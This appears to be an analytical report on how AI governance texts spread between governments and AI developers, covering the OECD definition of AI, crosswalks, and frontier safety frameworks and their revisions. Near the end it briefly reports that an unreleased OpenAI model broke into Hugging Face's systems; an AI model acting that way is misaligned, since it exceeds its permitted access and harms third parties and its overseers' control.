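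So only 13% of the citations between states show one state using another's work. The true share may be higher, since officials can learn from a document without copying it or saying so. But counting citations alone would give an entry in Ohio's reading list the same weight as a policy Ohio adopted from Washington.

At least four of the eight adoptions take material from Washington. The references also concentrate on a few states that published early, such as Oregon (August 2023), Washington and North Carolina (both January 2024). Early documents have had longer to collect citations, and the researchers did not adjust for this. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because California published in September 2023 and only four other states cite it. According to the paper's disclosure, the study's first author helped write Washington's guidance.

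This could be a small information cascade, with later states copying earlier ones instead of judging the advice for themselves. The citations don't show whether that happened, because a department that copied Washington's guidance might first have read it carefully and found it sound. The weak link between states' priorities and their circumstances is better evidence. States with large rural populations were no more likely to discuss rural schools, and states with more pupils learning English were no more likely to discuss those pupils. The one exception was that states with more Native American pupils were more likely to discuss tribal communities. If every department had started from local needs, more of these connections should have appeared. But with only 36 documents, the tests could have missed all but large differences.

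Copying between state departments also doesn't mean that the advice has much practical authority in classrooms. Memon and colleagues cite 2026 Gallup surveys in which 59% of educators used AI for schoolwork and teaching, but only 18% had received formal guidance from their school's administrators.

Alabama's guidance shows how one non-binding text can make another look compulsory. It includes a template policy that commits a school district to keeping a register of AI systems that are "not in compliance with the NIST framework" or with various laws. NIST's framework is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but a district that adopts the template will treat the framework as a requirement.

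### Which governments other governments cite

The school study covers one country and one subject. In *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) recorded the origin of each source cited in more than 1.2 million government documents on all subjects, published between 2000 and 2024. The documents came from Overton, a database of policy documents.

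Governments in poorer countries rely far more on foreign sources. In documents from African governments, only 13.2% of references to policy documents were to domestic ones. The figure was 73% for a UN group of mainly western European countries (the researchers counted the United States separately).

Governments that cite foreign sources mostly choose ones from rich countries. The researchers measured this with the H-index, which is usually applied to a scientist's publications. The United States scored highest, at 44, meaning that 44 of its documents had each received at least 44 citations from foreign governments. Britain came second with 32. For 30 countries, the researchers found no citations by foreign governments. The preference for rich countries' sources held in nearly every policy area, from health to foreign trade.

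An H-index of 44 is low for a database of this size. Governments abroad regularly cite only a few dozen documents from even the most-cited country, so the OECD's AI Principles are unusual in being so widely cited.

Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger give two possible explanations for the pattern, though they did not try to measure influence. Governments may consider evidence from rich countries more respectable, or they may find more of it because rich countries publish more and keep it online. The Overton database is also biased, because it is more likely to pick up a document that other documents in the database already cite.

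The study did not examine AI policy separately. If AI documents follow the same pattern, a long list of countries citing the OECD or NIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ministries with the most reason to cite a foreign framework are those that can't afford their own research and so are least able to check it.

### How the OECD's definition of AI spread

Influence is easier to trace when governments copy wording, and the wording they have copied most is the OECD's definition of an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic studies selected from 896. They concluded that most of the official definitions descend from the OECD's. The OECD's experts had adapted that definition from a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: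 A Modern Approach*.

The table compares the main parts of five versions.

| | OECD, 2019 | European Commission proposal, 2021 | NIST, 2023 | OECD, revised 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "software" | "engineered or machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "a given set" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
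| How it works | Not stated | Uses techniques listed in an annex | Not stated | "infers, from the input it receives" | "infers, from the input it receives" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
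| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "the environments they interact with" | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Not stated | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

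The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by listing techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. Negotiators later dropped the list. When the Council of the EU announced the final deal in December 2023, it said the compromise "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD" to separate AI more clearly from simpler software.

This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the lawmakers named their source and the Act's wording supports their account. The Act even keeps a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped by the time the Act became law.

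The EU also seems to have influenced the OECD. In June 2023, five months before the OECD finished revising its definition, the European Parliament adopted its own version, which included the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Both phrases then appeared in the OECD's new text. Members of the Parliament may have seen OECD drafts, so the dates don't prove who wrote the words first. But Sun and colleagues quote an OECD memorandum saying that one aim of the revision was "broad alignment" with definitions then under discussion in the EU. The EU's adoption of the OECD definition is therefore not an independent endorsement, because the OECD wrote it partly for the EU to adopt.

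Other lawmakers have used the revised text. The Council of Europe's convention on AI defines an AI system in the OECD's terms, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, and Texas's 2025 act both cover a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". California's SB 53 contains a similar phrase.

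The OECD's definition of AI has practical authority, since it changed what the EU and others wrote into law. Much of its appeal probably comes from coordination. A company that sells the same product in Europe and Texas would rather not check whether the product counts as AI under two unrelated definitions.

Even a poor definition has that advantage if it is shared, and Sun and colleagues think the OECD's has a serious weakness. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the AI system. In 2022 it merged this idea with the logic that turns the system's inputs into outputs. A single 2024 memorandum used "AI model" in five different senses, including a component of a system, a representation, and any function that maps inputs to outputs.

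This vagueness does little harm in a recommendation, but the EU AI Act gives some duties to companies that provide models and others to companies that provide systems. If a company adjusts a chatbot bought from a developer, its duties may depend on whether it changed the model or only the software around it. The OECD warned that its definition deliberately left liability aside, so lawmakers who rely on its account of models and systems are using it for a purpose the OECD disclaimed. The inconsistencies that Sun and colleagues quote from the OECD are real, although they have a reason to look for faults because they propose definitions of their own.

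### Who cites the OECD, according to the OECD

The OECD keeps a public list of governments and other institutions that have cited its AI policy website. The list had 15 entries from 2020 to 2026. They fall into four groups:

| What the entry concerns | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or commissioned work with the OECD | 5 | A framework for AI literacy in schools, written with the European Commission |
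| OECD data or research | 4 | A speech by the European Central Bank's chief economist |
| OECD definitions | 4 | The Council of the EU's announcement about the AI Act |
| The Recommendation or its Principles | 2 | A World Bank handbook for governments |

Only two entries are mainly about the OECD Principles. The World Bank's handbook suggests that governments can help to harmonise international AI policy by building on texts such as the Principles, and a page on a European Commission website records their 2024 revision. The central bank's speech is a borderline case because it uses an index of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation, but only as a source of data.

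The list covers citations of the website and was never meant to measure support for the Principles, so its total can include citations that imply no support. An economist who uses OECD figures on AI adoption, for example, expresses no opinion on whether AI should be transparent or fair. One entry is a report that the OECD itself published, commissioned by the South Korean government.

In some comments, the OECD also claims more than the accompanying extracts support. One extract, from a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, is only a web address in a footnote. The OECD says it cites the definition as "the primary international reference framework" for Congress's deliberations. In another comment, the OECD says NIST formally adopted OECD terminology "throughout" its framework, but the extract contains only one borrowed definition, of the term "AI actors".

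### What crosswalks commit governments to

Some governments have gone beyond citing each other's frameworks and matched them item by item. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, a voluntary Singaporean scheme for testing AI systems. In 2024, NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published two crosswalks between the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the first comparing their terms and the second their contents. NIST has also published crosswalks to ISO standards.

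Officials have to read both texts closely to produce a crosswalk, so a crosswalk is better evidence of attention than a mention in a speech. But it doesn't commit anyone to anything. A Singaporean company that has completed the AI Verify tests can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the AI RMF it has probably covered, but NIST hasn't agreed to accept the test results and doesn't certify companies against the AI RMF. Neither government has promised to keep its own text in line with the other's.

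Singapore has made stronger commitments on cybersecurity. Under agreements with Finland in 2021 and Germany in 2022, each country accepts the other's security label for certain smart devices as meeting a specified level of its own scheme. A manufacturer with a Finnish label can therefore skip some of the testing for a Singaporean one. The AI crosswalks would have a comparable effect only if the governments began to accept each other's assessments.

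Crosswalks can also make frameworks look more alike than they are. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the practitioner Dhiman (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act and identifies three differences that crosswalks tend to hide: the texts' legal status, what they govern and what they mean by risk.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the system counts as high-risk largely because of its purpose. The AI RMF advises the bank to measure the risk in its own circumstances, and that risk might be small. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the bank's procedures for managing all its AI. A crosswalk could reasonably place all three under "risk assessment", but the bank could hold an ISO certificate, have a careful assessment under the AI RMF, and still break the Act. Dhiman has not tested the proposed alternative,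 a five-layer classification, in real organisations, but this objection to simple crosswalks doesn't depend on whether the classification works.

Crosswalks also go out of date. In January 2023 NIST published a table comparing its account of trustworthy AI with several other texts, including the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Lawmakers changed the Act substantially over the following year.

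### When similar texts are not copies

National AI strategies have a lot in common. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 of them. Support for national AI research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. The researchers had to leave out strategies that weren't available in English, which may have made the rest look more alike.

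Governments could have arrived at the popular themes without copying each other or the OECD, since almost any government planning for AI would want more researchers, and few would come out against ethics. Ethical use appears in 92% of the strategies. If each government had decided independently whether to include it, with a 92% chance of doing so, any two strategies would both include it about 84% of the time. Faveri and Bhasin warn that resemblance can be a coincidence, or the result of governments responding separately to the same events.

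Different governments' documents may also be similar because of a common outside cause. In the school study, 97% of the documents discuss data privacy. Memon and colleagues suggest that this may reflect existing student-privacy laws, which apply in every state and are easy to cite. If so, two states' guidance would be similar because of federal law, even if one state also cited the other.

Even when one text did influence another, the direction can be hard to establish. Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies closely match the African Union's. But the African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, years after members such as Mauritius and Egypt had published theirs. Some of the match may be because the African Union drew on its members' ideas.

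A popular idea can also spread without a common text. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 17 registers in which governments and other bodies list the AI systems that public agencies use, checking which of 23 kinds of information each register covers. Registers that started within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than those that started further apart, and there was no clear regional pattern. The sample is too small to rule out copying, but there was no sign that one template had become dominant.

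Das and Guha also list possible evidence of influence, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional networks or a record of how officials made their choices. The EU's adoption of the OECD definition meets this standard because the Council named its source. Shared mistakes and unusual wording are also useful evidence because they are rarely coincidental. If another state's law repeated Montana's wrong number for ISO/IEC 42001, that would be better evidence of copying than shared commitments to transparency.

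### When the same words mean different rules

Governments that share a vocabulary may still impose very different duties. Schwab and colleagues studied general-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They looked at four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya had texts on all four subjects but no binding law on any.

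The study also found that no definition of general-purpose AI has spread the way the OECD's definition of an AI system has. Seventeen of the jurisdictions had definitions, 52 in total. The researchers checked these for six features, such as large scale and the ability to perform many tasks. Only the EU's definitions covered all six. Eighteen definitions covered none, because they defined generative AI by the kind of content it produces. The researchers had drawn the six features partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to do well, but that doesn't explain why the other jurisdictions differed so much from each other.

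Definitions of general-purpose AI were also more common in non-binding documents than in binding ones. Of the 20 binding instruments in the study, 15 imposed obligations without defining general-purpose AI or anything similar. Nearly half of the non-binding texts and strategies defined it. A researcher who collected definitions would therefore find many of them but learn little about what developers must do.

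*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines which words tend to appear near "safety" in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China. The closest associations were "health" and "security" in the EU's texts, "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, and "stability" and "evaluation" in the Chinese texts. The paper concludes that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name.

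That conclusion is probably too strong. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so some of the difference comes from translation. The researchers also compared different types of document, including a European product-safety law, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative. These would be worded differently even if their drafters agreed about AI. But a Chinese official and an American official who both endorse "AI safety" still may not have agreed on any particular test or prohibition.

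Vague grammar makes agreement easier. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed 47 AI governance texts, most of them non-binding, and found that they converge on safety, fairness and putting humans first. They point out that drafters often turn verbs into nouns. For example, "developers must protect users" becomes "the protection of users", which leaves out who has to act. Governments that disagree about who should be responsible can all sign the second version, but a court or regulator would have trouble enforcing it.

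### A medical belief that grew through citation

In one well-documented case from medicine, citations gave a belief authority that the evidence did not justify. Many researchers believed that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produce beta amyloid, and that this protein, best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg identified 242 papers that discussed the belief and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

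The network gave the impression of overwhelming support. It contained 220,553 supportive citation paths, meaning chains in which one paper cites another, which cites a third, and so on. Yet only a handful of the papers contained relevant experimental data. Greenberg identified three ways in which the belief had gained authority:

- *Citation bias.* Researchers mostly ignored the data that weakened the belief. Of the citations to ten early papers with original data, 94% went to the four that supported it and only 6% to the six that cast doubt on it.
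- *Amplification.* Most of the growth came from reviews and other papers that had no new data on the question and cited earlier papers instead.
- *Invention.* Some authors cited papers for claims that were not in them. In other cases a hypothesis in one paper became a fact in the papers that cited it.

Greenberg also obtained research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found that some applicants had used the same distorted citations to argue for money.

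Each of these distortions could occur with AI frameworks. Citation bias is hard to avoid because governments seldom announce that they have rejected a framework. The OECD's list of citations contains no critics. The OECD also describes a footnote as evidence of a "primary international reference framework", which resembles Greenberg's cases of invention, in which a claim grew stronger as it passed from one document to the next.

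The school guidance shows something like amplification. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the documents present personalised learning as a use of AI, often as a reason to bring AI into classrooms. The documents generally don't define the term or give examples of software that delivers it. A superintendent who read all 36 could easily conclude that the benefits were well established, when most of the documents had only repeated the idea.

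Greenberg could expose the problem because he checked why each paper was cited and followed the chains of citations back to the experiments. Researchers could do the same for a claim about an AI framework, such as the claim that companies using the AI RMF have fewer harmful incidents. They would collect the documents that make the claim, sort their citations into supportive, neutral and critical, and look for the original data. The studies of government documents described here mostly record whether one text cites or resembles another, so they can't show whether a framework's reputation is based on evidence that it works.

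The comparison with medicine has a limit, though. Citations can't change whether beta amyloid damages muscle, but a shared definition of AI can become more useful because more governments use it. A claim that a framework makes AI safer is like the medical claim, because citing it more often doesn't make it true.

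## How AI developers use each other's and governments' frameworks

AI developers borrow from one another's safety frameworks, regulators borrow from the developers, and the developers then cite the regulators. This makes it hard to tell how many of them have checked whether a practice works. But it is easier to test whether a framework has practical authority over developers than over governments, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it later did.

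### From one policy to twenty signatories

Frontier safety frameworks began as a proposal by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the idea to 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind released the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024.

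Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models for severe risks and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies.

Four more companies joined later, and an updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published frameworks. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline mattered. But in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised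 its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with starting the trend, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. They may have imitated Anthropic, or all three companies may have been responding to the same outside influences. All three knew of METR's proposal, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

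### One threshold in three versions

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and all three include one for biological and chemical weapons. In November, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy was still the latest one listed in METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

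| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help from the model | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What they could then do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
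| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company does | Keeps its present protections against misuse and theft, or stronger ones | Requires strong safeguards before release and security controls during development | Requires a safety case before outside release and recommends a security level |
| Next level up | Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Helping an expert create a novel threat, or completing the work without people | None |

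The design is the same in each case, and OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the same person, an amateur with some training. But the thresholds differ enough that a model could cross one and not another. Suppose tests show that a new model can help biology graduates produce a known toxin that might kill a few hundred people. The model has probably crossed OpenAI's threshold, since the toxin is a known threat, but it may not have crossed Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe. At Google DeepMind it would probably reach only a lower "tracked" level, which the company added in April 2026 for significant but not severe harm.

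### Borrowing with and without credit

OpenAI gives unusually specific credit for what it borrowed. It says in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind lists six sources in one footnote without explaining what it took from each. The sources include a British government paper on safety processes, METR's page on company policies, and documents by Anthropic and OpenAI.

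Some of the borrowing seems to be uncredited. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations. It describes evaluations that "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". The same twelve words appear in the framework that Google DeepMind had published six weeks earlier. Both companies also call their work on manipulation by AI exploratory, "subject to further research" and liable to be "substantially changed over time". OpenAI's introduction mentions METR's proposal and "industry best practices" but not Google. OpenAI may have adapted Google's text, or both may have used a common template, and either is much more likely than coincidence.

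Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both express security targets in levels that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Google DeepMind quotes RAND's warning that its detailed benchmarks were not a complete standard, and admits that RAND did not design the levels for the risk that a model undermines human control. It uses them for that purpose anyway because it knows of no more useful reference. Such use has given RAND's levels some practical authority as a common scale, partly because nobody has offered a better one.

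### Promises that the companies changed

Anthropic's central public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it changed the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

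Anthropic's reasons were that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's current policy obliges it to delay development in some circumstances, depending on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions, and wait if necessary. If a single rival adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises only a significant effort to match it. The company says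 it might also pause in other circumstances.

Its rivals Google DeepMind and OpenAI make similar allowances. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from releasing a model if a comparable one with weaker protections is already public. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025. Each company thus has a reason to watch the others, but that can lower standards as well as raise them, since one release with weak safeguards could give all three grounds to relax their own.

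Some smaller revisions also came at convenient times. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. Anthropic said the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of outside users, so a few insiders hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the company eased its own requirements shortly before they took effect.

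OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025, a change it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks into a category for further research.

Other revisions have made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and must obtain an outside review in some cases. Google DeepMind now recommends stronger security for models that could help people cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, describes it as an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

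### From companies to regulators and back

Anthropic also claims that the principles behind these voluntary policies helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. This is easy to believe for the two state laws, because both legislatures described publishing such frameworks as an industry best practice. The EU code has a more mixed origin. Independent experts prepared it in a process open to many stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but its basic requirement, a written framework that links levels of risk to safeguards, closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing since 2023.

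The influence then runs the other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter might shape expectations of developers worldwide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how that can happen, because the company wrote it to satisfy both California and the EU. Its wording comes from several places:

| Part of OpenAI's 2026 document | Where it appears to come from |
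|---|---|
| Upper two risk tiers for biological and cyber capabilities | OpenAI's own 2025 framework, almost word for word |
| Descriptions of cyber and weapons risks | The EU code, almost word for word |
| Harm from one incident of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | California's SB 53 |
| A model acting alone in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them | California's SB 53 |
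| General approach to managing risk | ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and METR's proposal, all of which OpenAI names |

Regulators had some effect. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document sets a far lower threshold for harm because California's law does. Because the EU code covers them, the document also brings back nuclear and radiological risks, as well as manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking.

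The effect on OpenAI's thresholds is much smaller. California lowered the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe, but OpenAI kept its old description of how capable a model must be to reach each upper biological and cyber tier. For manipulation, OpenAI set no graded tiers and argued that monitoring a model after release would work better than testing it beforehand.

OpenAI's references to government and international standards changed even less. It calls its approach "informed by" the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, but in that passage it names no practice that it took from either. It is more specific about information security, where it describes its programme as aligned with four other ISO standards and cites assessments by outside auditors. Readers can check a claim about an audit, unlike a claim to be "informed by" a framework.

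The most circular example is in Google DeepMind's footnote, which cites the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. That law requires developers to describe how they approach industry best practices, which come partly from companies like Google.

### Whether a regulator's adoption confirms anything

A regulator's adoption of a practice that companies invented is evidence for the practice only if the regulator is less likely to adopt bad practices than good ones. Suppose a regulator with few specialists adopts 90% of good industry practices and 80% of bad ones. Its adoption multiplies the odds that a practice is good by only 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8), which should raise an observer's estimate from 50% to 53%. If the regulator ran its own tests and adopted only 30% of bad practices but still 90% of good ones, its adoption would triple the odds and should raise the estimate from 50%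 to 75%.

In both cases, an observer learns nothing from companies citing the regulator if they would have cited it anyway. A developer that must comply with California's law will mention the law whether or not it makes models safer.

Regulators' departures from developers' frameworks are the best sign that they used their own judgement. The figure of 50 deaths in California's SB 53 and the EU code's requirement to cover manipulation did not come from OpenAI's framework, so they show that regulators thought about which harms to include. But both documents let developers decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, so neither confirms that any developer chose the right threshold.

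Regulators had already built on the idea of capability thresholds by February 2026, when Anthropic reported that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained unclear, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish.

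New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act a month after this admission. If regulators had merely been following Anthropic's lead, the admission might have made them hesitate. The signing is weak evidence that they weren't, because the state had settled on the bill's main features in December, and a law that requires companies to publish their thresholds may be useful even if the thresholds are vague.

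The EU's AI Office could become an independent check on developers' frameworks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the office their full frameworks, so its staff can compare thresholds that the public sees only in part. If the office published its own assessments, developers could cite an independent judgment. Until then, counting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, California and the EU as five separate endorsements of capability thresholds overstates the independent support for them.

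### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

Endorsing a framework takes little effort, so whether companies follow it is a better measure of its practical authority. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

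The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

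The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% instead, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues used only public documents and the companies had promised to report publicly under just one of the eight commitments. A developer may also have good reasons not to reveal how it guards its most valuable files, so the low security score partly reflects secrecy.

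Some of the high scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies with no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that had them averaged 84%. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The difference between joining an initiative and acting on it is clearest in the indicators on information sharing. All sixteen companies got credit for belonging to a forum because they had all joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Only seven could point to a forum that shared information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements to give the government non-public information.

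The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores for companies that never signed, or for the signatories before they signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others, and the first seven signatories scored much higher than the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to sell them.

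The wording of the commitments made scoring even harder. Companies committed to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without saying how, and the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, suit each company's role, and require a public progress report. *MIT Technology Review* had done an earlier check on the first anniversary, relying on the companies' own answers. It found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

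### When a company reaches its own threshold

Companies have sometimes followed their own frameworks at considerable cost. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

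In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Free Press Journal says only that Astra may have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many research projects were still on hold. OpenAI expected its new security controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%.

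Giving up weeks of training is much better evidence of a framework's practical authority than citing it. But the framework may not have been the main reason for the pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which might have led even a developer with no framework to pause. OpenAI said the new controls were not a direct reaction to the breach, but acknowledged that it had shown how urgent they were.

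OpenAI's response was also narrower than the rule. It paused some training and research, but the framework calls for a halt to further development, which could mean all work on the model. The company was rewriting the framework at the same time, so it may judge its next dangerous model by a different rule.

Anthropic also says that needing to meet the ASL-3 standard in its own framework led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but it also lists fairly frankly what did not work.

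### A higher floor or a standard of one's own choosing

Supporters of common frameworks argue that they raise the minimum that every developer must meet and make lapses visible. There is good evidence that they make lapses visible. Anyone can compare OpenAI's pause with its halt rule because OpenAI published the rule, and Anthropic's changelog shows when it narrowed ASL-3. METR can list the companies that missed the Seoul deadline because those companies had agreed to one. The minimum has also risen, at least for documentation. No developer had a frontier safety framework before September 2023, and California law now requires the largest developers to have one.

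Critics reply that companies are choosing the standard by which others will judge them. A developer sets the threshold, tests its own model against it and can change it before a result causes the company problems. Common frameworks can make this easier, because if regulators accept the industry's usual format, a company can satisfy them by following that format and still decide for itself how strict its commitments are.

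Companies' responses to SB 53 support the critics. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the most ambitious commitments out of it. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law. Its top biological and cyber tiers repeat the "Critical" thresholds of the 2025 framework, but the tier tables omit the instruction to halt development. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. Both companies keep their more ambitious policies as voluntary texts. A prosecutor might try to enforce those too, but would have a harder case.

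On balance, common frameworks have raised minimum standards for disclosure much more than for model safety. Outside checks could change that, and some are beginning. Roughly once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether those procedures produced good decisions.

### The Paris Call

The newest common text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, gives companies even more freedom. It was signed on 9 November 2026 at the end of a meeting where President Macron of France gathered about fifty politicians, executives and researchers, in Paris and online, to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

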